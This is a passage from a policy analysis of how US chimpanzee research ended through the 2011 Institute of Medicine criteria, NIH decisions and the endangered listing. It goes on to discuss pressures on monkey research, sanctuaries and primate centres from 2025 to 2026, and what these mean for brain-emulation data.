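In 2000 Congress passed the Chimpanzee Health Improvement, Maintenance, and Protection Act, or CHIMP Act, which created a federal sanctuary system for chimpanzees no longer needed in medical research. The Act gave NIH somewhere to send these animals but did not restrict research on chimpanzees. Chimp Haven, in Keithville, Louisiana, runs the sanctuary, where regulations in force since 2008 allow only non-invasive behavioural studies.

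In 2011, only 53 of NIH's more than 94,000 active projects used chimpanzees. The agency had funded 110 chimpanzee projects over the previous decade, including 44 on hepatitis, 13 on comparative genomics, 11 on neuroscience and nine on HIV. Some of these projects needed only genetic sequences or other material derived from chimpanzees.

### A cost-saving plan that led to a review

In 2010 NIH announced that it would move the chimpanzees at the Alamogordo Primate Facility in New Mexico to a research centre in San Antonio, Texas. The move would save $2 million a year and make the animals available again for invasive research, which agreements with the US Air Force ruled out at Alamogordo. Campaigners and primate experts objected, as did New Mexico's governor, Bill Richardson, whose state stood to lose a facility with about 35 employees. Three senators then asked the National Academies, which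 advise the government on science, to study whether research still needed chimpanzees. NIH suspended the move and gave the task to the Institute of Medicine, the Academies' health arm.

NIH asked the committee only whether chimpanzees were scientifically necessary. The committee agreed to leave cost aside, but it felt strongly that nobody could assess necessity without considering ethics. In its view, chimpanzees' genetic closeness to humans made them uniquely valuable for some research but also required a stronger justification for using them. The European Directive relies on the same idea of kinship, but the committee used it to support a test of necessity instead of a ban.

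### The Institute of Medicine's criteria

The committee published its report in December 2011. It recommended that NIH limit biomedical research on chimpanzees to studies that meet all three of these criteria:

1. No other suitable model is available for the research, whether in vitro (in cells or tissue outside the body), in another animal, or of some other kind.
2. Researchers cannot ethically do the work on human subjects.
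3. Forgoing chimpanzees would significantly slow or prevent important advances in preventing, controlling or treating life-threatening or debilitating conditions.

For comparative genomics and behavioural research, it set two criteria:

1. The study provides insight, unattainable by other means, into comparative genomics, normal and abnormal behaviour, mental health, emotion or cognition.
2. Researchers experiment only on acquiescent animals, with minimally invasive techniques and in a way that minimizes pain and distress.

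In both cases, the animals must live in natural habitats or in "ethologically appropriate" physical and social environments (ones suited to the species' natural behaviour). Research on stored samples is exempt from all of these requirements.

An acquiescent animal does not refuse or resist, and nobody has to threaten it into taking part. The committee still expected researchers to anaesthetize chimpanzees for some purposes, including brain scans and using biosensors to record from the nervous systems of freely moving animals. The second set of criteria was therefore more permissive than European law, under which anaesthetizing an ape purely for research probably counts as a forbidden procedure. But surgery to put electrodes deep in the brain would presumably not have counted as minimally invasive, so researchers following the American rules could not have made many of the recordings needed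 to emulate an ape.

The committee worded its third criterion for biomedical research in two ways. The formal recommendation requires that giving up chimpanzees would *significantly slow or prevent* an advance. An earlier list in the main text requires only that chimpanzees be necessary to *accelerate* one, which seems easier to satisfy.

### Applying the criteria

The committee applied its criteria to the main areas of current research. It would not accept a general claim that chimpanzees resemble humans as a reason for using them, nor the fact that scientists had used them before to test the same class of drug, nor the scarcity or price of another suitable species.

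| Use of chimpanzees | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Producing monoclonal antibodies (proteins that bind to a single target) | Not necessary | Other species and synthetic methods work equally well |
| Testing the safety of antibody drugs | Largely unnecessary in future; possible exceptions for drugs already in development | Several partial substitutes, used together |
| Respiratory syncytial virus, a major cause of lung infections in infants | Not currently necessary | Other animals catch it, and adult volunteers can be infected safely |
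| Drugs against hepatitis C | Not necessary | Cell cultures, and patients willing to join trials |
| A vaccine to treat hepatitis C | Not necessary | Infected people can test it |
| A vaccine to prevent hepatitis C | Evenly split | See below |
| Comparing a gene linked to language, FOXP2, in chimpanzees and humans | Meets the criteria | Unique insight, with no live animals required |

Hepatitis C drugs were an easy case, because regulators had just approved two developed without chimpanzees. Antibody drugs were harder, because bad results in chimpanzees had led companies to abandon several of them before human trials. The committee presumed this had spared people from harm. Tests in monkeys had revealed the same problems less reliably.

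But developers could instead choose antibodies that bind to the same target in monkeys, compare several antibodies against one target, engineer rodents to carry the human target, or start human trials with minute doses. The committee admitted that the engineered rodents alone would not change the need for chimpanzees much. It interpreted its first criterion generously by accepting a combination of imperfect methods as an adequate substitute.

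### The split over a preventive hepatitis C vaccine

Hepatitis C was infecting about 17,000 Americans a year, and between 130 and 170 million people worldwide had it. Chimpanzees and humans are the only species that catch the virus. Mice engineered to carry it either lacked a working immune system or had a mouse's immune response, so they could not show whether a vaccine would protect a person.

Researchers could vaccinate a chimpanzee, expose it to the virus on a chosen day and see whether it became infected. Half the committee thought this "challenge" experiment was a necessary step before human trials. They argued that without it, developers would lose important data on safety and protection, and weak vaccines might enter human trials and waste time and money. Those trials would be hard to run anyway, because most new infections in rich countries occur among people who inject drugs, who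 are hard to recruit and follow.

The other half thought that rodents and newer models could show that a vaccine provoked an immune response and was safe enough to try. Results in chimpanzees did not always predict results in people, and experiments often used too few animals to give statistically significant results. Giving up chimpanzees might push researchers to develop better models. These members also believed that trials in high-risk groups could succeed, and pointed out that every vaccine would eventually need human trials, whether or not it was tested in chimpanzees.

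All the members agreed that human trials could be ethical without chimpanzee data. They disagreed about how much time testing on chimpanzees first would save, which nobody could estimate with any confidence. The two wordings of the third criterion could lead to different conclusions, because tests that saved a modest amount of time might "accelerate" a vaccine, but skipping them would not "significantly slow" it.

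### NIH's decisions of 2013 and 2015

NIH accepted the committee's recommendations in December 2011. It stopped funding new chimpanzee projects while it worked out the details, but allowed existing ones to continue. A working group then produced 28 recommendations, and more than 12,500 people commented on them. In June 2013, NIH accepted 27 of the 28, some with changes. It did not accept a minimum of 1,000 square feet of living space per chimpanzee, which it considered expensive and poorly supported by evidence.

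Under the new policy, NIH would keep about 50 chimpanzees for research and retire most of the rest. The campaign group PETA (2013) expected at least 310 of the 360 federally owned animals to go to sanctuaries. A new panel that included members of the public would advise on whether proposed studies met the Institute of Medicine's criteria.

NIH's *Announcement of Agency Decision* (2013) sets out the objections NIH received and its replies. Many commenters wanted NIH to keep no chimpanzees in reserve. Supporters of the research asked for 200 instead of the planned 50, because some would grow old or catch infections that made them unsuitable, and NIH did not intend to replace them. They worried most about hepatitis C, for which they saw no adequate animal substitute, and about new diseases. NIH agreed that hepatitis C justified further use of chimpanzees if a study met the criteria, but it kept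 the figure of 50. Some commenters warned that NIH's refusal to house chimpanzees long-term for research on dangerous new diseases would threaten national security. NIH replied that laboratories working at the highest levels of containment already used monkeys and other models.

Other critics feared that the new panel would oppose research for non-scientific reasons and stifle behavioural studies, or that campaigners would demand the same scrutiny for other species. NIH rejected the worry about behavioural studies and said that the panel would only give advice, but made no promises about other species.

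After that, NIH received only one request to study a chimpanzee in two years, and the applicants withdrew it, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Retirement for All NIH Chimps* (Grens). Since June 2013, NIH had closed the biomedical projects that failed the criteria and approved no new ones (NIH, 2015). In November 2015, Francis Collins, then NIH's director, immediately ended the reserve, which made all of NIH's remaining chimpanzees outside the sanctuary system eligible for retirement. Collins said that research on other primates would continue.

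Collins took the lack of applications as evidence that scientists no longer needed the animals. He was probably mostly right, but the new rules may also have discouraged applications. A vaccine programme takes many years, and anyone planning one with chimpanzees in 2014 would have had to rely on an ageing colony that NIH would not replace and had promised to reconsider within five years.

### Antelopes and the endangered species list

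NIH's policy did not cover privately funded research on privately owned chimpanzees. The Fish and Wildlife Service closed most of this gap in 2015. It had listed chimpanzees as threatened in 1976 but exempted captive ones in the United States from the usual prohibitions. When it classified wild chimpanzees as endangered in 1990, it kept the exemption, partly because captive breeding might reduce the incentive to take animals from the wild.

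In March 2010 the Humane Society of the United States, the Jane Goodall Institute, an association of zoos and several other groups petitioned the agency to list every chimpanzee as endangered. The same year, hunting and ranching organizations cited the chimpanzee exemption as a precedent, arguing that if captive chimpanzees could have a separate status, so could three antelope species kept in captivity in the United States.

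When the agency first examined closely whether the Endangered Species Act allowed this, it concluded that the Act did not. According to the Federal Register (2015), the Act defines an endangered species by the danger to it across its "range", which the agency has always taken to mean its range in the wild. Captive animals have no separate range and so cannot have a separate status. In 2013 the agency refused to delist the antelopes and proposed to end the exemption for chimpanzees. The new listing took effect on 14 September 2015.

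Since then, anyone who wants to do research that could harm a captive chimpanzee has needed a permit from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service. The agency grants permits only for scientific purposes that benefit the species in the wild, or for work that helps chimpanzees breed or survive, according to *US Fish and Wildlife Service Finalizes Rule Listing All Chimpanzees* (2015). It also promised to work with biomedical researchers to permit studies that must use chimpanzees. It's not obvious how a study of a purely human disease could meet those conditions. *Captive Chimpanzees To Be Classified As Endangered* (Alford, 2015) reports that some biomedical groups feared the listing would impede critical research. Two months after the rule took effect, NIH knew of no one who had applied for a permit to do such research.

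If the agency had interpreted "range" differently, private laboratories could have continued research on chimpanzees. The listing did not depend on judging whether chimpanzees suffer in laboratories or whether medicine needs them.

### What happened to the hepatitis C vaccine

Researchers went ahead with a human trial of a preventive vaccine in 2012. They assigned 548 people who inject drugs to receive either the vaccine or a placebo. Kimberly Page and colleagues reported the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021. The vaccine did not prevent chronic infection, which developed in 14 people in each group among those who followed the full protocol. It did provoke the intended response from immune cells in most recipients, and infected recipients had lower peak levels of virus than infected people who received the placebo.

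The result gives some support to both halves of the committee. Those who doubted that anyone could run a trial in a high-risk group were wrong, although the trial took nine years from start to publication. A small 2006 experiment in chimpanzees had also been misleadingly hopeful, because a similar vaccine protected most of the animals from acute hepatitis.

But other evidence from chimpanzees had pointed to a problem with the vaccine, which trained the immune system to attack non-structural proteins. The virus makes these proteins inside infected cells but does not carry them on its surface. The Institute of Medicine had noted in 2011 that, across chimpanzee studies, responses to the surface proteins seemed important for protection, while responses to non-structural proteins might even be harmful. Supporters of chimpanzee research could argue that more experiments would have settled the question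 before 548 people took part in a trial. The committee's sceptics could answer that small groups of animals had produced conflicting evidence for years.

Losing the chimpanzees matters less now because the hepatitis C drugs that followed those approved in 2011 cure almost all patients within a few months. Some researchers have therefore proposed vaccinating healthy volunteers, deliberately infecting them, and then curing anyone the vaccine fails to protect. The Dutch government had considered deliberately infecting people unacceptable in 2003, when it exempted the hepatitis C project from its ape ban. Trials in volunteers may now be able to replace the one use of chimpanzees that half the committee still thought necessary.

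Ending safety tests of antibody drugs on chimpanzees may have done harm too, but it would be very hard to detect. If a drug harms someone in an early trial, nobody can be certain that a test on a chimpanzee would have revealed the problem first. The committee thought these tests were already disappearing, since American regulators did not require them and companies were increasingly avoiding them.

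### A vaccine for the apes themselves

The clearest loss may have been to research intended to help apes. Ebola has killed large numbers of wild gorillas and chimpanzees, and conservationists want to protect them with a vaccine hidden in bait. In *The Final (Oral Ebola) Vaccine Trial on Captive Chimpanzees?* (2017), Peter Walsh and colleagues described testing a vaccine on ten captive chimpanzees, six by mouth and four by injection. The vaccine was a modified rabies virus that carries an Ebola protein.

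Antibodies rose at similar rates in both groups, and none of the animals had serious health complications. The team did not expose the chimpanzees to Ebola, so the trial showed an immune response but not protection. Walsh and colleagues regretted that vaccine research on captive chimpanzees was now effectively banned in the United States.

The ban was more practical than legal. The Fish and Wildlife Service can issue a permit for work on a vaccine for wild apes. But a vaccine trial also needs a laboratory with captive chimpanzees, and money for human medical research had paid for those laboratories. The Institute of Medicine's committee accepted that research to preserve the species might require chimpanzees, but noted that NIH would not support it unless it had a direct application to human health. When medical researchers stopped needing the animals, conservation researchers lost laboratories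 they could not have afforded on their own.

### Why the research ended without a ban

The research became dispensable mainly because better substitutes became available. If hepatitis C researchers had still lacked cell cultures in 2011, the committee would probably have found chimpanzees necessary for developing drugs, and NIH would have had much less freedom to withdraw.

The expense of keeping chimpanzees mattered because the expected benefit of research on them had fallen so far. NIH put the lifetime cost of caring for one chimpanzee at $300,000 to $500,000 and called this a considerable deterrent to breeding more. But a new colony of 50 would have cost $15 million to $25 million over several decades, which was very little for an agency that spent about $30 billion a year at the time. NIH would surely have paid that if it had expected the animals to yield an important vaccine. Cost had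 also helped start the process indirectly, since NIH was trying to save money when it announced the move from Alamogordo.

Campaigners did not get the law they wanted from Congress, but they turned that announcement into a national controversy and helped bring about the review. Their petition also led the Fish and Wildlife Service to reconsider the status of captive chimpanzees. Few scientists in the field had much to lose. Closing all 53 projects would have affected at most about one in 1,800 of the projects NIH funded.

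Because NIH controlled the money, it could then stop breeding, freeze new grants and close the reserve without Congress. It supported about two-thirds of the country's research chimpanzees in 2011, and many of the private ones lived at centres that also depended on its funding. These administrative decisions were easier to reverse than a statute, at least until the animals had retired or died. Some companies, including the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline, had meanwhile given up chimpanzee research voluntarily. NIH could put similar pressure on American projects to map monkey brains, many of which it funds, but it has no such influence over the programme led from Shanghai.

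### Retiring the last chimpanzees

Moving the animals to Chimp Haven took much longer than deciding to retire them. In 2013 NIH said that the sanctuary lacked space and that funding limits in the CHIMP Act kept the agency from paying for an expansion. Congress relaxed those limits later that year. By then many of the chimpanzees were old, and a dispute began over whether the frailest should move.

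In 2018 a working group advised NIH to relocate every chimpanzee unless the move was extremely likely to shorten its life. More than 4,000 people sent comments, and the agency said it remained committed to retiring the roughly 255 animals still waiting, according to the Humane Society. A year later, a panel of NIH veterinarians judged that moving the last 44 chimpanzees at Alamogordo would put them at serious risk. NIH (2019) decided to keep them there for the rest of their lives. In September 2021 NIH (2021) reached the same decision about 49 of the last 51 at the Keeling Center in Bastrop, Texas. By then it had moved 203 animals to the sanctuary.

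The veterinarians were weighing a stressful journey to a strange place against staying with familiar companions and keepers. Michigan Public (2022) reported that nine of the roughly 85 chimpanzees left in research facilities were probably fit to travel but stayed because each had a close bond with one that was not. Campaigners answered that sanctuaries had successfully moved seriously ill chimpanzees for decades (AAVS, *NIH finally agrees to release Alamogordo Chimps to Sanctuary*, 2024). They challenged the decision on Alamogordo, and in 2022 a federal judge in Maryland ruled that NIH had violated the CHIMP Act by refusing to transfer the chimpanzees there.

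NIH reversed its position on Alamogordo in late 2024, citing staffing problems. The Independent reported that the contractor expected many of its staff to retire by July 2025 and was struggling to replace them at such a remote site. Only 23 chimpanzees remained there, about half as many as in 2019, and most of the others had presumably died. Keeping the chimpanzees there had seemed safer than moving them, but it required staff who would stay for as long as the animals might live.

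NIH reconsidered after that transfer, and on 18 November 2026 its director, Jay Bhattacharya, announced that the chimpanzees at the Keeling Center, the last that NIH owns outside the sanctuary, would go to Chimp Haven after all. Newsroom America's *NIH to Move Last Remaining Owned Chimpanzees from Texas Center* (2026) reports that transfers should begin in early 2027 and that when each animal moves will depend on its health and social group. NIH still says that the chimpanzees' illnesses increase the risk of harm during the journey and while they settle in. Prada's *America's Last NIH Research Chimps Are Retiring* (2026) counts 33 of them, many between 30 and 50 years old.

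## Monkeys: the line the ape bans drew, and the pressure to move it

*NIH Will Move the Last Chimpanzees Used in Experiments to Sanctuary*, a November 2026 press release from the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, asks federal leaders to let monkeys retire to sanctuaries too. This request would have had little chance in 2015, when Francis Collins closed the NIH's chimpanzee reserve but said research on other primates would continue. European law had made the same distinction in 2010. But since the spring of 2025, American health officials have been trying to cut back monkey research as well. Anyone building an emulated macaque would need that research for nearly all their recordings from living brains.

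### Why monkeys stayed on the permitted side

Governments could give up chimpanzee research partly because scientists could use monkeys instead, as most HIV and malaria researchers already did. If a government banned monkey research, its scientists would have no similar animal to use and would have to make do with mice, human volunteers, cell cultures and computer models.

Monkey research is also far bigger than chimpanzee research was, and many more careers and companies depend on it. Templeton (2026), in *OHSU board greenlights plan for fewer monkeys in research, investments in alternatives*, reports that one centre in Oregon has 4,500 monkeys, about 5% of the research primates in the United States. That implies roughly 90,000 animals nationwide, nearly a hundred times the 937 chimpanzees available for research in 2011.

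Most laws nevertheless treat monkeys as a special case. In Britain, scientists may use primates only when no other species would suit the purpose, and the same rule protects cats, dogs and horses. *Ethics of primate use* attributes such provisions to public concern and describes the result as a mixture of fixed duties and the weighing of consequences. The British list seems to reflect how much people care about each animal more than how sentient it is, since pigs are not included.

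### The European draft and Article 8

The European Union came close to a much tighter rule. In September 2007, 433 members of the European Parliament, more than half, signed a declaration calling for an end to experiments on apes and wild-caught monkeys and for a timetable to replace all primates in research. The European Commission's draft of the new Directive, published in November 2008, would have let laboratories use monkeys only to study life-threatening or debilitating human conditions or to preserve the species. This limit covered even basic research, so a neuroscientist studying how macaques recognise faces would have had to connect the project to a disease.

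Research funders, scientific societies and drug companies lobbied against this, with Britain's Wellcome Trust and Medical Research Council among the most active. They argued that nobody can tell in advance which basic findings will lead to a treatment. Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, for example, grew partly out of basic work on the movement circuits of monkeys. Parliament agreed and voted in May 2009 to remove the disease condition.

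The final text of 2010 is a compromise. Article 8(1) allows procedures on monkeys only where there is a scientific justification that no other species would do, and only for one of these purposes:

- basic research, with no link to a disease required;
- research to preserve the species;
- applied medical research, or the development and testing of products such as drugs, if it aims to prevent, diagnose or treat debilitating or potentially life-threatening conditions in humans.

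The last condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because the Directive defines "debilitating" as any reduction in a person's normal physical or psychological ability to function. A government can also ask for an exception for applied work that does not meet it.

Mapping a monkey's brain or recording from it counts as basic research, so it is lawful in the EU if the authorities approve the project. The 2008 draft might have made little difference, because the planners of the big mapping programmes already justify them mostly by the diseases they hope to treat, and a laboratory collecting data for an emulation could have done the same. The draft would have seriously hindered only scientists who said they were simply curious or wanted to emulate a monkey.

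Parliament did not get its timetable. In 2017 the Commission's scientific committee on health and environmental risks (SCHEER) updated its advice on primates, concluding that they were still essential in some areas, including neuroscience, vaccine research and drug safety. It also concluded that no one could set a date for phasing them out, given the state of the science. It recommended more work on alternatives and better data sharing.

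Padrell, Llorente and Amici (2021) reviewed evidence about the same animals in *Invasive Research on Non-Human Primates* and supported a ban. Their disagreement with SCHEER is only partly about facts. SCHEER was asked whether science still needed primates, while Padrell and colleagues concentrated on primates' complex cognition and the lasting harm that invasive research does to them, which count against the research even if it is useful.

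### A limit that no benefit can outweigh

Before approving a monkey experiment, European authorities weigh the expected harm to the animals against the expected benefit. This method works less well for large brain projects, because almost any harm to a few dozen macaques can seem small compared with a possible cure for dementia, however remote that cure is. In 2020 the philosopher Tom Buller proposed a threshold standard for invasive primate research, with the major brain projects in mind.

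A threshold is a requirement that a project must meet however good the balance of harm and benefit looks. Some thresholds set a minimum for necessity, as the Institute of Medicine did for chimpanzee research with a list of criteria that a study had to meet in full. Others set a maximum for harm. *Harms and deprivation of benefits for nonhuman primates in research* criticizes current guidelines for permitting most primate research as long as laboratories meet minimal welfare standards and expect medical advances, and argues for a limit on risk comparable to those that protect vulnerable human subjects. For young children, who cannot consent, ethics committees generally accept only slight risks in research that offers them no benefit, however terrible the disease under study.

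The threshold would matter a great deal for emulation. Researchers who trace fibres with a virus operate on a macaque once and kill it some weeks later. Those who record from a macaque's neurons while it behaves may implant electrodes, train it for months and hold its head still for hours at a time. A moderate limit on suffering could allow tracing but stop these recordings, leaving modellers with maps and very little recorded activity. Both kinds of work would have to stop if the limit were as low as the one for children, or if the animal's death counted as a harm.

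The Directive already sets a weak threshold by forbidding procedures that cause severe, probably long-lasting suffering that can't be relieved, although governments may seek exceptions. Defenders of monkey research object that any stricter limit would eventually block an experiment that could have saved many lives. This is true, but it is equally true of the limits on research with children, which few people want to abolish. The disagreement is therefore about whether a monkey's claim to protection is similar enough to a child's, and people can't settle that just by setting a threshold.

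### American policy since 2025

The United States has moved against monkey research by administrative decision, as it did with chimpanzees. The Transmitter's *Two primate centers drop ‘primate’ from their name* (2026) describes the main steps. In April 2025 NIH said it intended to reduce animal use in the research it funds, and the Food and Drug Administration shared plans to phase out animal testing. In July NIH said it would stop issuing calls for proposals that exclusively supported animal models. According to PETA's *Save Money, Save Monkeys*, one call that funded work on pregnant macaques closed early as a result. In September NIH began allowing researchers to spend grant money on retiring their animals (Templeton 2026, *OHSU board contemplates closure of primate research center*).

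The language became stronger late in the year. In December Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that the heads of the department's main agencies were "all deeply committed to ending animal experimentation", and that he wanted to end all imports of research primates. Twenty congressional offices then asked NIH to end its funding of the national primate centres within three to five years, according to *FASEB Takes Action to Support National Primate Research Centers* (Cobb, 2026). FASEB, a federation of biological societies, wrote to some of the signatories to defend the centres.

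NIH's funding of monkey research has changed less than its public statements about it. Under the July 2025 rule, scientists can still use monkeys if they propose them alongside other methods. Deborah Fuller, who directs the primate centre at the University of Washington, said the centre's applications had never proposed work exclusively with animal models. One campaigner, in GreaterGood's *White House Cuts Put The Lives Of Lab Monkeys On The Line*, complains that NIH has approved dozens of new primate experiments while talking about cutting back. Meanwhile, a Senate committee wanted to give NIH $30 million to breed more monkeys, according to AAVS's *Stop Senate from giving $30M to NIH for primate breeding* (2025), an appeal from an anti-vivisection group that opposed the idea.

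The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) went furthest, telling its staff in November 2025 to end all monkey research by the end of the year. Scientific American's *CDC to End Monkey Research Program* says the decision affected about 200 macaques in Atlanta used to study HIV, hepatitis and other infections. The order reportedly came from Kennedy. JoAnne Flynn, a tuberculosis researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, feared that the agency would halt studies halfway through and lose their potential findings. Nancy Haigwood, a former director of the Oregon centre, pointed out that the CDC's studies were a very small part of American monkey research and that the rest would continue.

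Haigwood was right about the scale, since 200 monkeys are only about one in 450 of those in American research. But CDC made its decision in an unusual way. NIH had an outside committee review the uses of chimpanzees before it withdrew, but nobody seems to have done this for CDC's macaques. If one secretary can end the programme in a few weeks, a later secretary can restart it, at least if the animals and staff are still there.

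### Where CDC's macaques should go

In May 2026 CDC announced that it would send about 160 rhesus and pigtailed macaques to a sanctuary in Texas run by Born Free USA. Six of the seven national primate centres and more than a dozen allied organisations objected in a letter to Jay Bhattacharya, then director of NIH and acting director of CDC. The Oregon centre, whose university was negotiating with NIH at the time, did not sign. The Washington centre, WaNBRC, published the letter.

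Most of the letter is about macaque behavior. Macaques form strict hierarchies, and many of these animals had lived alone or in pairs for most of their lives. The CDC planned to move them in batches of about 25 and combine them into two large groups. The signatories recommended starting with groups of four to ten, and predicted severe fighting, injuries and deaths if the sanctuary went faster. They also doubted that a sanctuary with one veterinarian could manage this.

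In *The Industry Is Fighting for Control of CDC's Monkeys*, Soffes (2026) replied for the campaign group Rise for Animals that laboratories had isolated the monkeys and were now using the effects of isolation as a reason to keep them. The letter criticised the sanctuary's accreditation because its inspection reports are confidential, but Soffes noted that laboratories boast of an accreditation whose reports are also confidential. She also suspected the motives of Alpha Genesis, a commercial breeder that had offered to take the monkeys for under $100,000 and called them an "invaluable domestic resource".

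Both sides may have a point. Putting dozens of unfamiliar adult macaques together is dangerous, and one of the signatories was a primate sanctuary. But Alpha Genesis wanted the monkeys at least for breeding, which most people wouldn't call retirement. Isolation was also an old complaint. The Hastings Center's *The Case for Phasing Out Experiments on Primates* cites an analysis of records from two large facilities, where primates had spent an average of 53% of their lives housed alone.

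On 20 June CDC gave way and invited bids, but only from sanctuaries with the same accreditation, which ruled out most breeders and laboratories. Govly's *CDC Solicitation for Lifetime Sanctuary Care of Non-Human Primates* (2026), a copy of the notice, mentions about 130 animals, while NAVS's *Progress Report* (2026), from another anti-vivisection group, still gives 160. Alpha Genesis protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over federal contracts. GAO's *Alpha Genesis, Inc. (75D30126Q79062)* (2026), posted in August, records the protest's dismissal. CDC does not seem to have announced where the monkeys will live.

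There was no such fight over NIH's chimpanzees in 2013, because hardly any scientists still wanted to use them. Macaques are scarce and laboratories will pay for them, so retiring a colony also takes animals away from other researchers.

### The primate centres in late 2026

NIH funds seven national primate centres, which run their own research, breed monkeys and sell some to other laboratories. The Oregon centre receives the largest basic grant, $13.7 million, according to The Transmitter's *Oregon primate center scientists fight proposed sanctuary transition*. In early 2026 NIH offered to help turn the centre into a sanctuary, and in February its host, Oregon Health & Science University, agreed to negotiate. That month Bhattacharya said he was working to convert at least one of the seven centres, according to OPB's *OHSU’s leadership proposes a compromise for the primate research center*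 (2026). In The Transmitter's *Oregon primate research center to negotiate with NIH on possible transition*, Cory Miller, a neuroscientist in San Diego, said that using money earmarked for research to reduce research was unprecedented.

The plan failed over money. The university's negotiators found that a sanctuary would need 17 to 40 years of funding from Congress, which nobody could promise. "The costs to run the center do not disappear when the science stops," the university's president, Shereef Elnahal, told the board. Ending experiments in a colony of 4,500 still leaves thousands of animals to feed and house, most of them for many years.

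On 27 July the board voted unanimously for something in between. The centre will shrink its colony substantially, stop selling monkeys to other institutions, keep only research that nobody else can do, and put more work into alternatives. It may lose its place among the seven. The Transmitter's *Oregon primate research center to downsize monkey colony, pivot to non-animal models* reports that the board set no deadline or target size. It also reports that Elnahal had told staff a week earlier to expect little change for a couple of years. Christopher Kroenke, who studies brain development at the centre, called the result a step forward compared with six months before.

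The political and financial pressures on the centre are hard to separate. Campaigners had paid for billboards and television advertisements against it, and the state legislature had temporarily barred it from receiving state money. But it was also losing money. In a report, the university blamed rising staff costs and fairly flat income, and said that about 78% of the centre's operating spending went on clinical care, the colony, the site and administration. Other centres have similar costs. In a statement published by the American Society of Primatologists (ASP), primatologists and primate veterinarians warned that institutions doing primate research often receive overhead payments of around 80% on top of their grants, and that proposed caps of 15 to 30% would threaten their survival. Such a cap could close a primate centre even if no official had decided that monkey research is wrong.

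All seven centres remain open. Rise for Animals' *NIH Is Building the Future—and Funding the Past* (2026) complained in late October that NIH was still paying for them. By July four had dropped the word "primate" from their names or websites. Washington's did so partly to keep reviewers from rejecting an application over a single word. The Transmitter's *U.S. national primate research centers face an uncertain future* (2026) reports that the centres have flat funding and are looking for ways to adapt while China builds up its own.

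### Whether neuroscience can do without them

Miller, J. Anthony Movshon and Doris Tsao make the neuroscientists' case most fully in *Without monkeys, neuroscience has no future*, published in The Transmitter. They credit monkey research with the implants that let paralysed people control robotic limbs, and with the ideas about vision that inspired deep learning. They say this research takes less than 1% of NIH's budget. They do not expect companies to take over this research, because it takes too long to produce a return and companies keep their results to themselves.

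The three authors work in a field that would shrink if they lost the argument, though this doesn't make them wrong. A more serious weakness in their case is that past successes don't prove monkeys are still necessary. The Institute of Medicine's committee rejected that kind of argument for chimpanzees, and the essay in the Hastings Center's collection calls for the same critical, use-by-use analysis for monkeys. But the essay proposes giving the job to people who already agree that ending primate research is a worthwhile goal, which would make the findings easy to dismiss.

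A fair review would probably allow more exceptions for monkeys than the committee allowed for chimpanzees. By 2011, hepatitis C researchers had cell cultures and willing patients as alternatives to chimpanzees. Scientists studying how thousands of neurons work together while an animal makes a decision have no comparable substitute, because cells in a dish can't make decisions and surgeons can put electrodes in a person's brain only for medical reasons. The case for using monkeys is weaker when researchers do so out of habit or because a regulator once asked for it.

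### Research that moved to China

Opponents of restrictions often say that restrictions only move the work to China. Miller, Movshon and Tsao count 23 government-backed monkey research facilities there, against seven national centres in the United States. The comparison is rough because it omits the many American universities and companies that keep their own monkeys, and because facilities vary greatly in size. Still, monkey research in China is growing. In 2018 Mu-ming Poo's institute in Shanghai announced the first macaques cloned from another macaque's body cells. Chinese scientists also face fewer regulatory barriers to invasive work on living monkeys.

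The best-known scientist to make the move is Nikos Logothetis, who studied vision and brain imaging in macaques at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen. In 2014 German television broadcast footage that an animal-rights activist had secretly filmed while working as a caregiver in his laboratory. Logothetis called the footage misleading. According to The Psychologist, he said it presented a rare emergency after surgery as typical and that the caregiver had deliberately provoked signs of stress. After months of protests and threats, he announced in 2015 that he would give up monkey research. In 2018 prosecutors charged him with waiting too long to put sick monkeys down. The Max Planck Society took him off animal research while the case was open, and it ended without a trial.

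In January 2020 Logothetis said he would move to a new primate centre in Shanghai and co-direct it with Poo, who now chairs the brain-mapping consortium. The plans allowed for up to 6,000 monkeys. Logothetis praised China's skill in genetic engineering and said its authorities and public were much more accepting of the work.

Monkey research was legal in Germany throughout, and other laboratories in Tübingen continued it, so no ban forced him out. He left because of the protests, the prosecution and a lack of support from his employer, and because Shanghai offered him something he could hardly have had in Germany even in a calmer year. A change in the law would not have been enough to keep him. His case is therefore weak evidence of what a ban would do.

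A shortage of monkeys has pushed research in the same direction. China was once a leading exporter of research monkeys but stopped in 2020, just as laboratories everywhere wanted more for work on COVID-19, according to Fortune's *Solving ‘the next public health crisis’ is being undermined by a shortage* (2023). The United States already had too few and still does. In 2023 a committee of the National Academies concluded that relying on imported monkeys endangered American research and urged NIH to expand domestic breeding. The Oregon centre, which sold 120 monkeys to outside researchers in its 2024–25 grant year, now intends to stop.

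Kennedy's proposal to end imports would make the shortage worse. It may also be hard to carry out while exporters are eager to sell. Indonesia has just resumed monkey exports (Rise for Animals, *Animal Research News Roundup*, 2026). If American drug companies could neither import monkeys nor breed enough, many would probably pay laboratories abroad to do their tests, including some in China, which kept its monkeys.

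| Case | Main cause | What happened to the research |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch chimpanzee projects, 2001–03 | Rules | Some moved to the United States |
| Logothetis, 2014–20 | Protest and prosecution, plus better facilities abroad | Moved to Shanghai |
| American monkey shortage since 2020 | Supply | Delayed or dearer at home; an advantage for laboratories in China |
| CDC, 2025 | An order from above | Ended, with no sign that it moved |
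| Oregon centre, 2026 | Money and political pressure | Shrinking slowly; no sign yet that it has moved |

The only clear case of rules moving primate research abroad therefore involves apes, not monkeys. No country with a large monkey programme has banned the work, so the claim that a ban would send it all to China has never been properly tested. The claim is still plausible, because China has the animals, facilities and official support, and so offers more than the United States offered Dutch researchers in 2003. But much of the Chinese growth would have happened anyway, because the country was investing heavily in brain research before American policy changed. A Western ban would speed up a shift already under way, though some researchers would switch to mice or human patients rather than emigrate.

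### What this does to the data for an emulation

Restrictions on monkeys would affect the two main kinds of emulation data very differently. A synapse-level map needs only a dead macaque's brain, which a sanctuary could supply. A sanctuary with 130 ageing macaques will have several deaths a year. If it let technicians preserve the brains quickly, a mapping project could continue in a country that had ended all monkey experiments, although old brains are not ideal and some of these animals carried infections.

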